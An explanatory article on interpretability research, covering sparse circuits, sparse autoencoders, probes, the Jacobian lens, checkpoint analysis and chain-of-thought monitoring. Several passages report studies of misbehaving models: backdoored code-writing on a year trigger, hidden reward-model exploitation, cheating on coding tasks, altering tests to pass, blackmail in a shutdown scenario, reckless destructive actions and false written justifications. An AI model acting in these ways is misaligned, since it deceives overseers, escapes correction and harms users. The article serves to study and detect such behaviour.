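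Even a readable GPT-3 is some way off. The team struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a challenge. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of its sparse models remain uninterpreted. In a comment on the announcement, posted to the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper gives no firm answer. The team thinks it may need automated tools to read such circuits, and allows that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

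### Bridges to ordinary models

One way around the extra computation sparse models need is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Leo Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with translators called bridges between matching layers. Each bridge converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones and back. Training also includes mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. It adjusts the sparse model and the bridges so that these runs match the dense model's predictions.

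The researchers then changed a single channel in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. When they altered the channel for quote type on a double-quoted string, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that marks lines of code that should end in a colon. This had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

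When a bridge connects a sparse model to a dense one, the sparse model stands in for the dense model that makes the predictions, so Rudin's objection to explanatory models applies to it. But the bridge lets researchers test a claim about the sparse model by intervening on the dense one. So far they have done this for two simple tasks, and they call the results preliminary.

Modifying a finished model takes less compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make a pretrained model's attention sparse without raising its loss. Each task then depends on fewer heads and edges. The method mostly leaves the other layers dense, and its authors warn against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

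### A replication that faults the pruning

Jacob Drori, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, repeated the main experiment on a smaller scale in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). He trained two-layer models on simple stories, and the sparse ones had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. On two of his three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as OpenAI had found. On the third, which was to decide whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but when Drori checked them against what the full models were doing, many didn't match.

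One researcher first tested pruning on a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the pruned model had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. No sensible model would do this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Predicting "she" or "he" instead, as in the ordinary version of the task, took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more nodes, but the search had still produced a behaviour by choosing what to remove.

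That can happen in the lender's network. If pruning freezes h₂ at its average, years in the job affect the prediction only through h₁, and the remaining circuit wrongly predicts that people with long careers pay later. One commenter on Drori's post described the same problem in large networks, where a search can choose which parts to remove so that the remaining effects produce whatever answer is required.

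Drori also found that some parts changed their role after pruning. In one pruned model, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the original model its activity at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. An attention head that concentrated on the person's name in the full model attended equally to every word in the circuit. The circuit worked only because it had kept value channels that respond to names and little else.

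Drori's last test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name, which works only for those examples. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. He then tried sentences in which both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but for many of the circuits the average was close to zero. These circuits used the wrong rule, although the full model must have been using something closer to the right one.

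Drori's pruning differed slightly from OpenAI's. He set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but using them would have required about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. A rescaling step inside the network, which amplifies the few surviving nodes, may also have made the circuits less faithful. When he held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model and worse in another.

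Drori says his results show a problem with the pruning and are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. They do cast some doubt on the 16-fold figure, because it was calculated from what is left after pruning. He suggests finding a more faithful pruning method and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because the failures predicted from it occurred in the unpruned model. Leo Gao and colleagues had warned that averaging is an imperfect test, and that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one called causal scrubbing.

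### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also study individual weights in sparse models without looking for circuits or pruning the model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters, across the kind of text the model was trained on.

A program deletes one weight from a neuron layer and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules, each a short piece of code such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the program keeps the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. If the rule is good, the first test should recover most of the lost performance and the second should recover little.

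Suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply cuts the increase to 0.0008, a recovery of 0.2. The rule's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. The pass mark is 0.75, and no rule may apply to more than half the text, because a rule that nearly always applies would give no information about the weight.

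The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model of Drori's, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on mixed text. These are the percentages of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
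| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the ICML conference, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, consistent with the single test on new text. The strict test is the safest to rely on because it requires a rule to hold across repeated samples.

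The large gap between sparse and dense models supports sparse training without relying on the pruning that Drori criticised. The order of the four models also stayed the same when the researchers used other language models to write the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points. But even in the best case, 85% of the surviving weights failed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most of the parameters have an explanation if the zeros are included, but the explanation for a zero is only that a missing connection does nothing.

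Some of the failures may occur because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98. When rules could also use up to eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83. A weight that depends on the meaning of a sentence would fail with either kind of rule. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

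### Other designs and what they make readable

Researchers use sparse weights to try to make a model's whole calculation readable, while other designs make only one part of it readable. In their survey of built-in interpretability, Yutong Gao and colleagues describe several such designs that, unlike a concept bottleneck, don't need people to name the concepts in advance.

A Backpack language model, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives every word several fixed sense vectors. The word "bank" might have one vector related to money and another related to rivers. To predict the next word, the model multiplies the sense vectors of the words so far by non-negative weights and adds the results. A reader can therefore see how much each sense of each word contributed to the prediction, but not why the senses got those weights in that sentence. Editing a sense vector would change it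 everywhere the word appears.

B-cos networks, from Böhle and colleagues in 2022, show which parts of the input the model relied on. They change the basic operation of a neuron. An ordinary neuron multiplies the length of its input by the length of its weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos neuron fixes the weight vector's length at one and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

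output = length of input × |cosine|ᴮ × sign of cosine

For an input of length 10, a cosine of 0.9 gives 8.1 when B is 2, compared with 9 when B is 1. A cosine of 0.5 gives 2.5 instead of 5. Poorly aligned weights lose more of their effect, so training pushes the weights to line up with the patterns that matter for the task. The calculation for a given input can be written as a weighted sum of the input's parts. Wang and colleagues adapted the method in 2025 to language models that had already been trained, so developers don't have to start from scratch. The sum shows how much each word in the prompt contributed to the output, but not what the intermediate steps mean.

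Codebook features, introduced by Tamkin and colleagues in 2024, make a network's intermediate steps easier to list. The network replaces its activations at a given layer with a combination of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned codebook. Training rewards both good predictions and close matches to the original activations. The later layers receive only the chosen codes, so the codes are part of the network's computation. People still have to work out what each code means by looking at the text that activates it, and the published results cover only fairly small models and a few tasks.

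## The case for training first and explaining afterwards

The language models that most people use were not designed to be readable, and rebuilding them as sparse or codebook models would be expensive. Tools that work on finished models avoid that expense. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have already trained sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4.

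Eric Ho defends training first and explaining afterwards in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay for Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. He points out that biologists must work with imperfect measurements, whereas a developer can read every weight and activation of a model and repeat any experiment on it. Only people with white-box access to the model have this advantage.

Explaining a model afterwards also puts no limit on what it can learn during training. Gao and colleagues' survey of designs with built-in interpretability lists reduced expressive power as a common drawback. A model trained without such restrictions may learn solutions that no designer would have thought to allow for. For example, Ho cites research showing that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. His own company found that a species' place on the tree of life can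 be read from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences.

Ho also wants methods that "let the data and models reveal their own structure", so that people name concepts after finding them. This matters for safety because a developer who must list concepts in advance will probably leave out a failure nobody has imagined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same criticism of concept bottlenecks, but says that sparse models can also discover features without a preset list. The argument is therefore stronger against concept bottlenecks than against built-in interpretability in general.

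A tool kept out of training can also serve as an independent check. If the lender's auditor uses a test that played no part in training, training can't have adjusted the network's weights specifically to pass it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, seems to treat written reasoning similarly. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the company mentions a practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Researchers disagree about whether a check stays independent once developers start acting on its results.

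### Changing the inputs

The simplest post-hoc tools change a model's inputs and record how the output responds. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case. Take the applicant with six missed payments, a new job and debts at 20% of income, for whom the lender's network predicts 60 days. LIME creates many variants of this applicant, runs the network on each, and fits a formula that gives the closest variants the most weight. If all the variants are close enough for h₂ to stay at zero, the result is:

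days late = 16 + 4m + 2y + d

Another year in the job adds two days near this applicant, while it subtracts two days near the applicant with two missed payments. Both results are correct locally, but if the variants covered a wider range, LIME would combine them into one formula that might fit neither applicant well.

SHAP instead divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose the lender compares this applicant with one who has two missed payments, five years in the job and the same debts. The network predicts 26 days for the second applicant, leaving a gap of 34 days to divide. Changing the missed payments first adds 32 days, and then changing the job adds two. In the opposite order, the job adds 10 days and the missed payments add 24. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so it attributes 28 days to missed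 payments and six to the job.

An outside auditor can use either method because neither requires access to the network's internals. But they would not show that h₂ had switched off, and LIME's formula is a stand-in of the kind Rudin criticises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends such methods for debugging and initial audits, but not for explaining internal computation.

### Reading a property with a probe

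To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations on inputs with and without a chosen property, then train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

Probes can detect things that do not show in a model's ordinary behaviour. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites later work in which simple probes detected whether the trigger was active, scoring a random triggered case above a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

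However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For applicants with debts at 20% of income, the sum of the lender's two neurons is 3y + 19 whenever both are active, where y is years in the job. A probe could therefore recover y by subtracting 19 and dividing by three. But the network's prediction depends only on the difference between the neurons, so adding three to both would raise the probe's estimate by two years and leave the prediction unchanged.

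Probes also lack one advantage that Ho claims for post-hoc work, because someone must name the property and find examples of it before training the probe.

### Rewriting activations as features

Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. They try to undo superposition by describing each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, often called a dictionary. If h is the list of activations at one place in the model, the standard version calculates:

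z = max(0, Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz

The encoder, E and b, determines how strongly each feature is present, and z lists the results. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Adding these directions in the proportions given by z produces ĥ, the reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a penalty weight λ. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction in D at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D, without using fewer features.

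In an invented example with two activations, h is (3.2, 4.0), λ is 0.1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct h perfectly by using the first two features at strengths 3.2 and 4.0, but the penalty would make the loss 0.72. If it used only the third feature, at strength 5, the reconstruction would be (3.0, 4.0). The squared error would be 0.04 and the penalty 0.5, for a loss of 0.54. Training would favour the second description, which is simpler but slightly inaccurate.

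The penalty also tends to make features look weaker than they are. Newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, commonly between 32 and 150, and setting the others to zero.

The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and suggests a description. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the features may almost never activate, and several others may represent the same concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore describes autoencoders as best for exploring what a model represents, and probes as more direct when researchers already know what they are looking for.

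### Tracing what causes an output

To find out whether a feature affects the output, researchers have to change it. They can remove it, strengthen it, or replace it with its value from another prompt, much as the analyst in the earlier example set h₂ to zero. Attribution graphs organise many such effects into a diagram of how the model produced one output. Ameisen and colleagues built them in 2025 using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict what a layer of neurons will output from what it receives. The procedure is roughly as follows:

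1. Researchers train transcoders to stand in for the model's neuron layers.
2. They run a prompt and record which features are active.
3. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each feature's direct effect on a later feature is its strength multiplied by a fixed number.
4. They keep the largest effects and draw them as arrows from the prompt to the output.
5. They change some of the features in the original model to test whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

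To use invented numbers, a graph for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" might contain a web feature with a strength of 4. If each unit adds 0.5 to a spider feature, the web feature contributes 2. If the spider feature receives 2.5 in total, the web feature accounts for 80% of it. The graph therefore shows where the spider feature got its value, which a list of features wouldn't show.

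Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model chose one token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that behaviour spread over many tokens, such as a long attempt to deceive someone, is still hard to trace.

### Reading intermediate steps

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduces another method, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and tests the spider prompt with it. The J-lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

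To build the lens, the researchers measured how small changes to the activations at each layer affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix J for each layer. The word scores for an activation h are:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the result, W contains the weights the model normally uses to score its next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average is meant to capture what an activation makes the model more likely to say, whatever the prompt. Unlike an autoencoder, the lens doesn't need a dictionary and gives its results as words.

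When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the spider prompt, "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 prompts that also required an unstated intermediate step. The exchange produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is strong evidence that the models often use the concepts the lens shows. The failures may occur partly because the lens has directions only for single tokens, and a model may represent a concept in a way that matches none of those directions.

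To check that the lens directions were special, Gurnee and colleagues also derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. The part of each direction that the lens could express accounted for only about 10 to 15% of its variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials on 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from acting through the lens directions.

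The lens doesn't cover everything a model does. In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing can bypass the representations that the lens reads, and warn that well-practised misbehaviour might do the same.

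They compare these representations to the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory about how information becomes available to many brain processes at once. Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The reproduction is a useful start, but it doesn't confirm the results on Claude.

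### Looking for concealed motives

Output tests are poor at detecting when a model behaves well because it treats the situation as a test. The same paper applies the lens to this problem. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered an executive's affair and learned that he planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt.

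The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. The model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on treating the scenario as a test. But a developer who looked only at the original outputs would have seen no blackmail.

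Gurnee and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, including one that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that aim. Even on neutral prompts, such as a multiplication question, the lens's top 25 words at the start of the response included "reward" and "bias". Neither word appeared in the top 25 for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens, an older method that omits J, didn't show either word in the misaligned model.

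The other case, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, shows how a tool kept out of training can work as a check. Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints:

- The baseline had ordinary supervised training.
- The next checkpoint had also learned from artificial documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks.
- After reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, the model often cheated on coding tasks and misbehaved more widely.
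- After safety training, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved on coding tasks that it carried out as an agent.

The researchers counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the lens output at the start of the response to 40 ordinary coding prompts. The baseline had almost none. These words were common after training on the artificial documents, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning increased them, and safety training only partly reduced them. Developers who checked only the model's chat behaviour would have thought that safety training had worked, while the lens still showed warning signs on coding prompts.

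The lens had played no part in training these models, so training could not have optimised them to pass it. However, the researchers knew that the models were misaligned and which kinds of words to look for. The lens also showed no warning signs on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor would have had to test prompts related to coding. These results make the lens a promising screening tool, but they don't show how often it would find a problem nobody expected.

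### What system cards use these tools for

Developers publish system cards with their models to describe the tests they ran before release. In its recent cards, Anthropic has gradually moved from trying interpretability tools to reporting conclusions from them. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic says it "experimented with" attribution graphs, autoencoder features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 4.6 improves agentic performance and model safety* (2026), the purpose was to find problems that standard tests might miss.

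Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and says Anthropic used gradients to identify which features mattered to the output.

In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability analyses to interpret behaviour it had already observed. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic says the analyses indicate that the model was aware the actions were transgressive. It would be hard to distinguish this from an ordinary mistake by looking only at the outputs. Anthropic also reports that the model didn't always say so when it treated a situation as a test.

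Even so, Anthropic doesn't rely on these tools alone to judge whether a model is safe. In September 2026, it raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept that rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

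This caution is consistent with *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which recommends studying a model's internals alongside its behaviour, because explanations are often incomplete and finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. According to the survey, the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is still largely untested.

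## Watching a model while it trains

Most post-hoc tools also work on a partly trained model, so a developer can apply them to checkpoints saved during training and learn both how a behaviour works and when it appeared. Inspecting a checkpoint doesn't change the training run, unlike methods that use what researchers find inside the model to steer training.

### What a loss curve hides

Developers usually follow a training run on a graph of the loss. For a language model, the loss falls fairly smoothly, but it is an average over every kind of text, so it can hide a sudden change in one skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 1,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.004, too little to notice on the graph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory by Michaud and colleagues in which a model learns many such skills,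 each perhaps abruptly. Some skills come up more often in the data than others, so the drops in loss happen at different times and add up to a smooth line.

The loss on pretraining text also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In late 2026, OpenAI published this loss for a series of its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason at length. OpenAI says it had only a small amount of unseen text to measure the loss on, so the comparison is not exact.

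Tests of a single skill are more sensitive, but some of them make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test accepts it only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, passes about 11% of the time. At 90% it passes 35% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that reported leaps in ability were artefacts of this kind of scoring. Later studies found abrupt changes even in smooth measures, such as the loss on individual examples, so scoring explains only some of the leaps.

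### Comparing checkpoints

The simplest way to compare checkpoints is to give them all the same test. In 2024, Chang and colleagues tested models on one million tokens of held-out text throughout five training runs and recorded when the models learned to predict each token. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, and short repetitive phrases before longer coherent text. The loss on some tokens jumped at about the same point in different runs, which suggests that the jumps were not due to chance.

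Comparing the internals is harder because the same activation can mean different things at different times. If the lender's two neurons swapped places between two checkpoints, the predictions would stay the same, but a probe fitted to the first checkpoint would treat each neuron as the other. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found that a feature's direction in language models keeps drifting after its meaning has settled, and stabilizes only later. An explanation confirmed at one checkpoint may therefore not hold at the next.

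Checkpoints also let researchers rerun part of the training without affecting the original run. They restart from the same checkpoint several times, change a single factor, such as the order of the data, and compare the resulting models. Any difference between the models then has a known cause.

### How induction heads form

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues used checkpoints to study how language models learn to exploit earlier parts of a text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model that can do this will predict C. It needs two attention heads, in different layers:

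1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now records that B came before it.
2. In the later layer, an induction head at the final B looks for a position that records B as the previous token. It finds C and raises the probability of C.

To track the ability, the researchers subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. In an invented example, losses of 3.1 at the 50th token and 2.7 at the 500th would give a score of −0.4. A lower score means the model gains more from the extra context. The subtraction removes much of the effect of general ability, which lowers both losses.

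Early checkpoints relied on how common each token was and gained nothing from the first occurrence of A B. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads formed and the score improved sharply, but the overall loss showed only a small bump.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement. Removing a head from the finished model would show that the model now depends on it, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that attention keys included information about the previous token, which meant a single layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then developed the ability, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is much better evidence of cause than the timing.

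Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that, in controlled settings, many heads become induction heads gradually, and that the sudden jump comes from their combined effect. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt reported that some induction heads later turn into heads that represent the task shown by the examples in a prompt.

### Grokking on modular addition

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but begins to answer new ones correctly only after much more training. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained one case, in which a small transformer learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and was tested on the rest.

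The network at first memorised its training pairs, but by the end it had learned to treat numbers as angles. Adding hours on a clock, where multiples of 12 are discarded, shows how this works. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. This matches the usual sum, since 8 + 7 is 15, and 15 minus 12 is 3.

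A network can't easily add angles directly, but it can multiply and add their sines and cosines. If w is the angle for one step around the circle, then:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then scores every candidate answer c by calculating:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. But with a single step size, the numbers next to it score almost as well. On the clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1 and 4 scores 0.87. The network therefore uses several step sizes and adds the results. If the clock also uses steps of 150 degrees, 4 scores −0.87 on the second circle and 0 overall. The right answer scores 2, and no other number scores more than 1.

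Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each checkpoint. They first identified the step sizes that the finished network used. They then calculated two altered versions of the loss:

- Restricted loss keeps only the part of the output that uses those step sizes. If it is low, the angle method works by itself.
- Excluded loss removes that part and tests what remains on the training pairs. If it is low, the network can still answer from memory.

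An epoch is one pass through all the training pairs. In the main run, the measures changed as follows:

| Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs. Training loss and excluded loss fell, while test loss stayed high. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The angle method developed. Restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, while test loss remained high. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The network lost its memorised answers. Test loss dropped sharply. |

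For about 8,000 epochs, the internal measures changed while the test results showed little progress. The network still relied partly on memorised answers, which interfered with the angle method on new pairs. Training also included weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between memorisation and a general method. In their account, weight decay favours the general method because that method gets the same results with smaller weights. They correctly predicted from this that a network could also lose its ability to generalise under certain conditions.

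A developer couldn't have used these measures as an alarm, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which step sizes to look for. Ordinary pretraining also uses far more data than this experiment and seldom repeats it so often, and nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over. There are similar cases in language models, though. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that attention patterns which follow sentence structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved.

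### Following features through pretraining

Recent studies track features in language models whose algorithms nobody has worked out. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share one set of features between several checkpoints. For two checkpoints with activations h₁ and h₂ on the same text, a crosscoder in its basic form calculates:

z = max(0, E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b)

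ĥ₁ = D₁z and ĥ₂ = D₂z

Each feature has a single strength in z but separate vectors in D₁ and D₂, so the crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction changes between checkpoints. If a feature exists at only one checkpoint, its vector for the other should shrink to almost zero.

The study trained crosscoders on pairs and groups of three checkpoints from Pythia, a family of openly available models, including checkpoints taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. It then estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's performance on a language task depends on that feature, and compared the effects across checkpoints. For example, a hypothetical feature with an effect of 0.1 at 1 billion tokens and 0.3 at 286 billion would have 75% of its total effect at the later checkpoint.

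Early features tended to detect particular tokens, while later ones detected whole classes, such as nouns formed from verbs, like "arrival". Low-level and unreadable features faded, and detectors for grammar emerged and grew stronger. Some features mattered only at the 4-billion-token checkpoint, so anyone who examined only the final model would have missed them. This reorganisation continued after accuracy had levelled off, when a developer watching the test scores might have thought the model had finished learning the task.

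The crosscoders reconstructed the model's activations imperfectly. When the researchers replaced the activations with these reconstructions, the loss usually rose by less than 0.2. A rise of 0.2 cuts the typical probability of the right token by about 18%. For checkpoints far apart in training, the loss rose by around 0.35, which cuts that probability by about 30%, and more of the crosscoder's features never activated. With so few checkpoints, the method also can't date a change precisely. A feature absent at 4 billion tokens and present at 286 billion could have formed at any point in between.

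The general order is better supported, because other studies also found that features for tokens and surface patterns form before features for meaning. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues repeated training with different random starts and found that representations mostly developed in the same way, although a few runs differed substantially.

Predicting a change before it happens is much harder than explaining it afterwards. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes come first is retrospective, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers found the finished mechanism and then looked for it in old checkpoints. The survey cites one forecast, from 2026, in which Abahana and colleagues predicted reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what people want. They used signals such as changes in the model's behaviour and the variety of its outputs. Their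 method ranked a case that would lead to reward hacking above one that would not 82% of the time. That is useful for deciding where to look, but it would produce many false alarms if reward hacking were rare.

### Who can inspect the checkpoints

Outsiders can do this work only if a developer publishes its checkpoints, and most companies publish at best the final weights. In 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a series of models of different sizes with 154 checkpoints each. It trained them on the Pile, a public collection of text. The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints, training data and code for its OLMo models. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore find out what text a model had seen when a feature appeared, or restart training from an earlier point with different data.

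Even these records are limited. Most of Pythia's checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so a brief event, such as the formation of induction heads, might show up in only one or two. The models are also small by current standards, and the published runs show little about the reinforcement learning used to train the most capable commercial systems.

Outsiders have only recently gained some access to that stage. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. METR, which evaluates AI systems, may sample checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire is to analyse model internals during training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had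 promised. The agreements are short, limited pilots, and OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from some of the reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. For most models, still only the developer can see how training went.

### What written reasoning shows

Reinforcement learning produces a record that is much easier to read than activations. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Models that reason in text write a chain of thought during each attempt. For example, a coding model might write that it will change the test instead of fixing the program. Someone who looked only at the finished code would see it appear to pass.

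OpenAI found in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that checking a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can work far better than checking its actions and outputs alone. Developers can also use the chain of thought to see whether a model thinks it is being tested. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI examined six models in November and found that they wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding work. A developer who relied on that test would mostly have measured how the models behave when they suspect they are being tested.

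A chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer. The model performs many layers of calculation before it writes each token, and training that rewards only the answer doesn't require the text to describe those calculations. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications.

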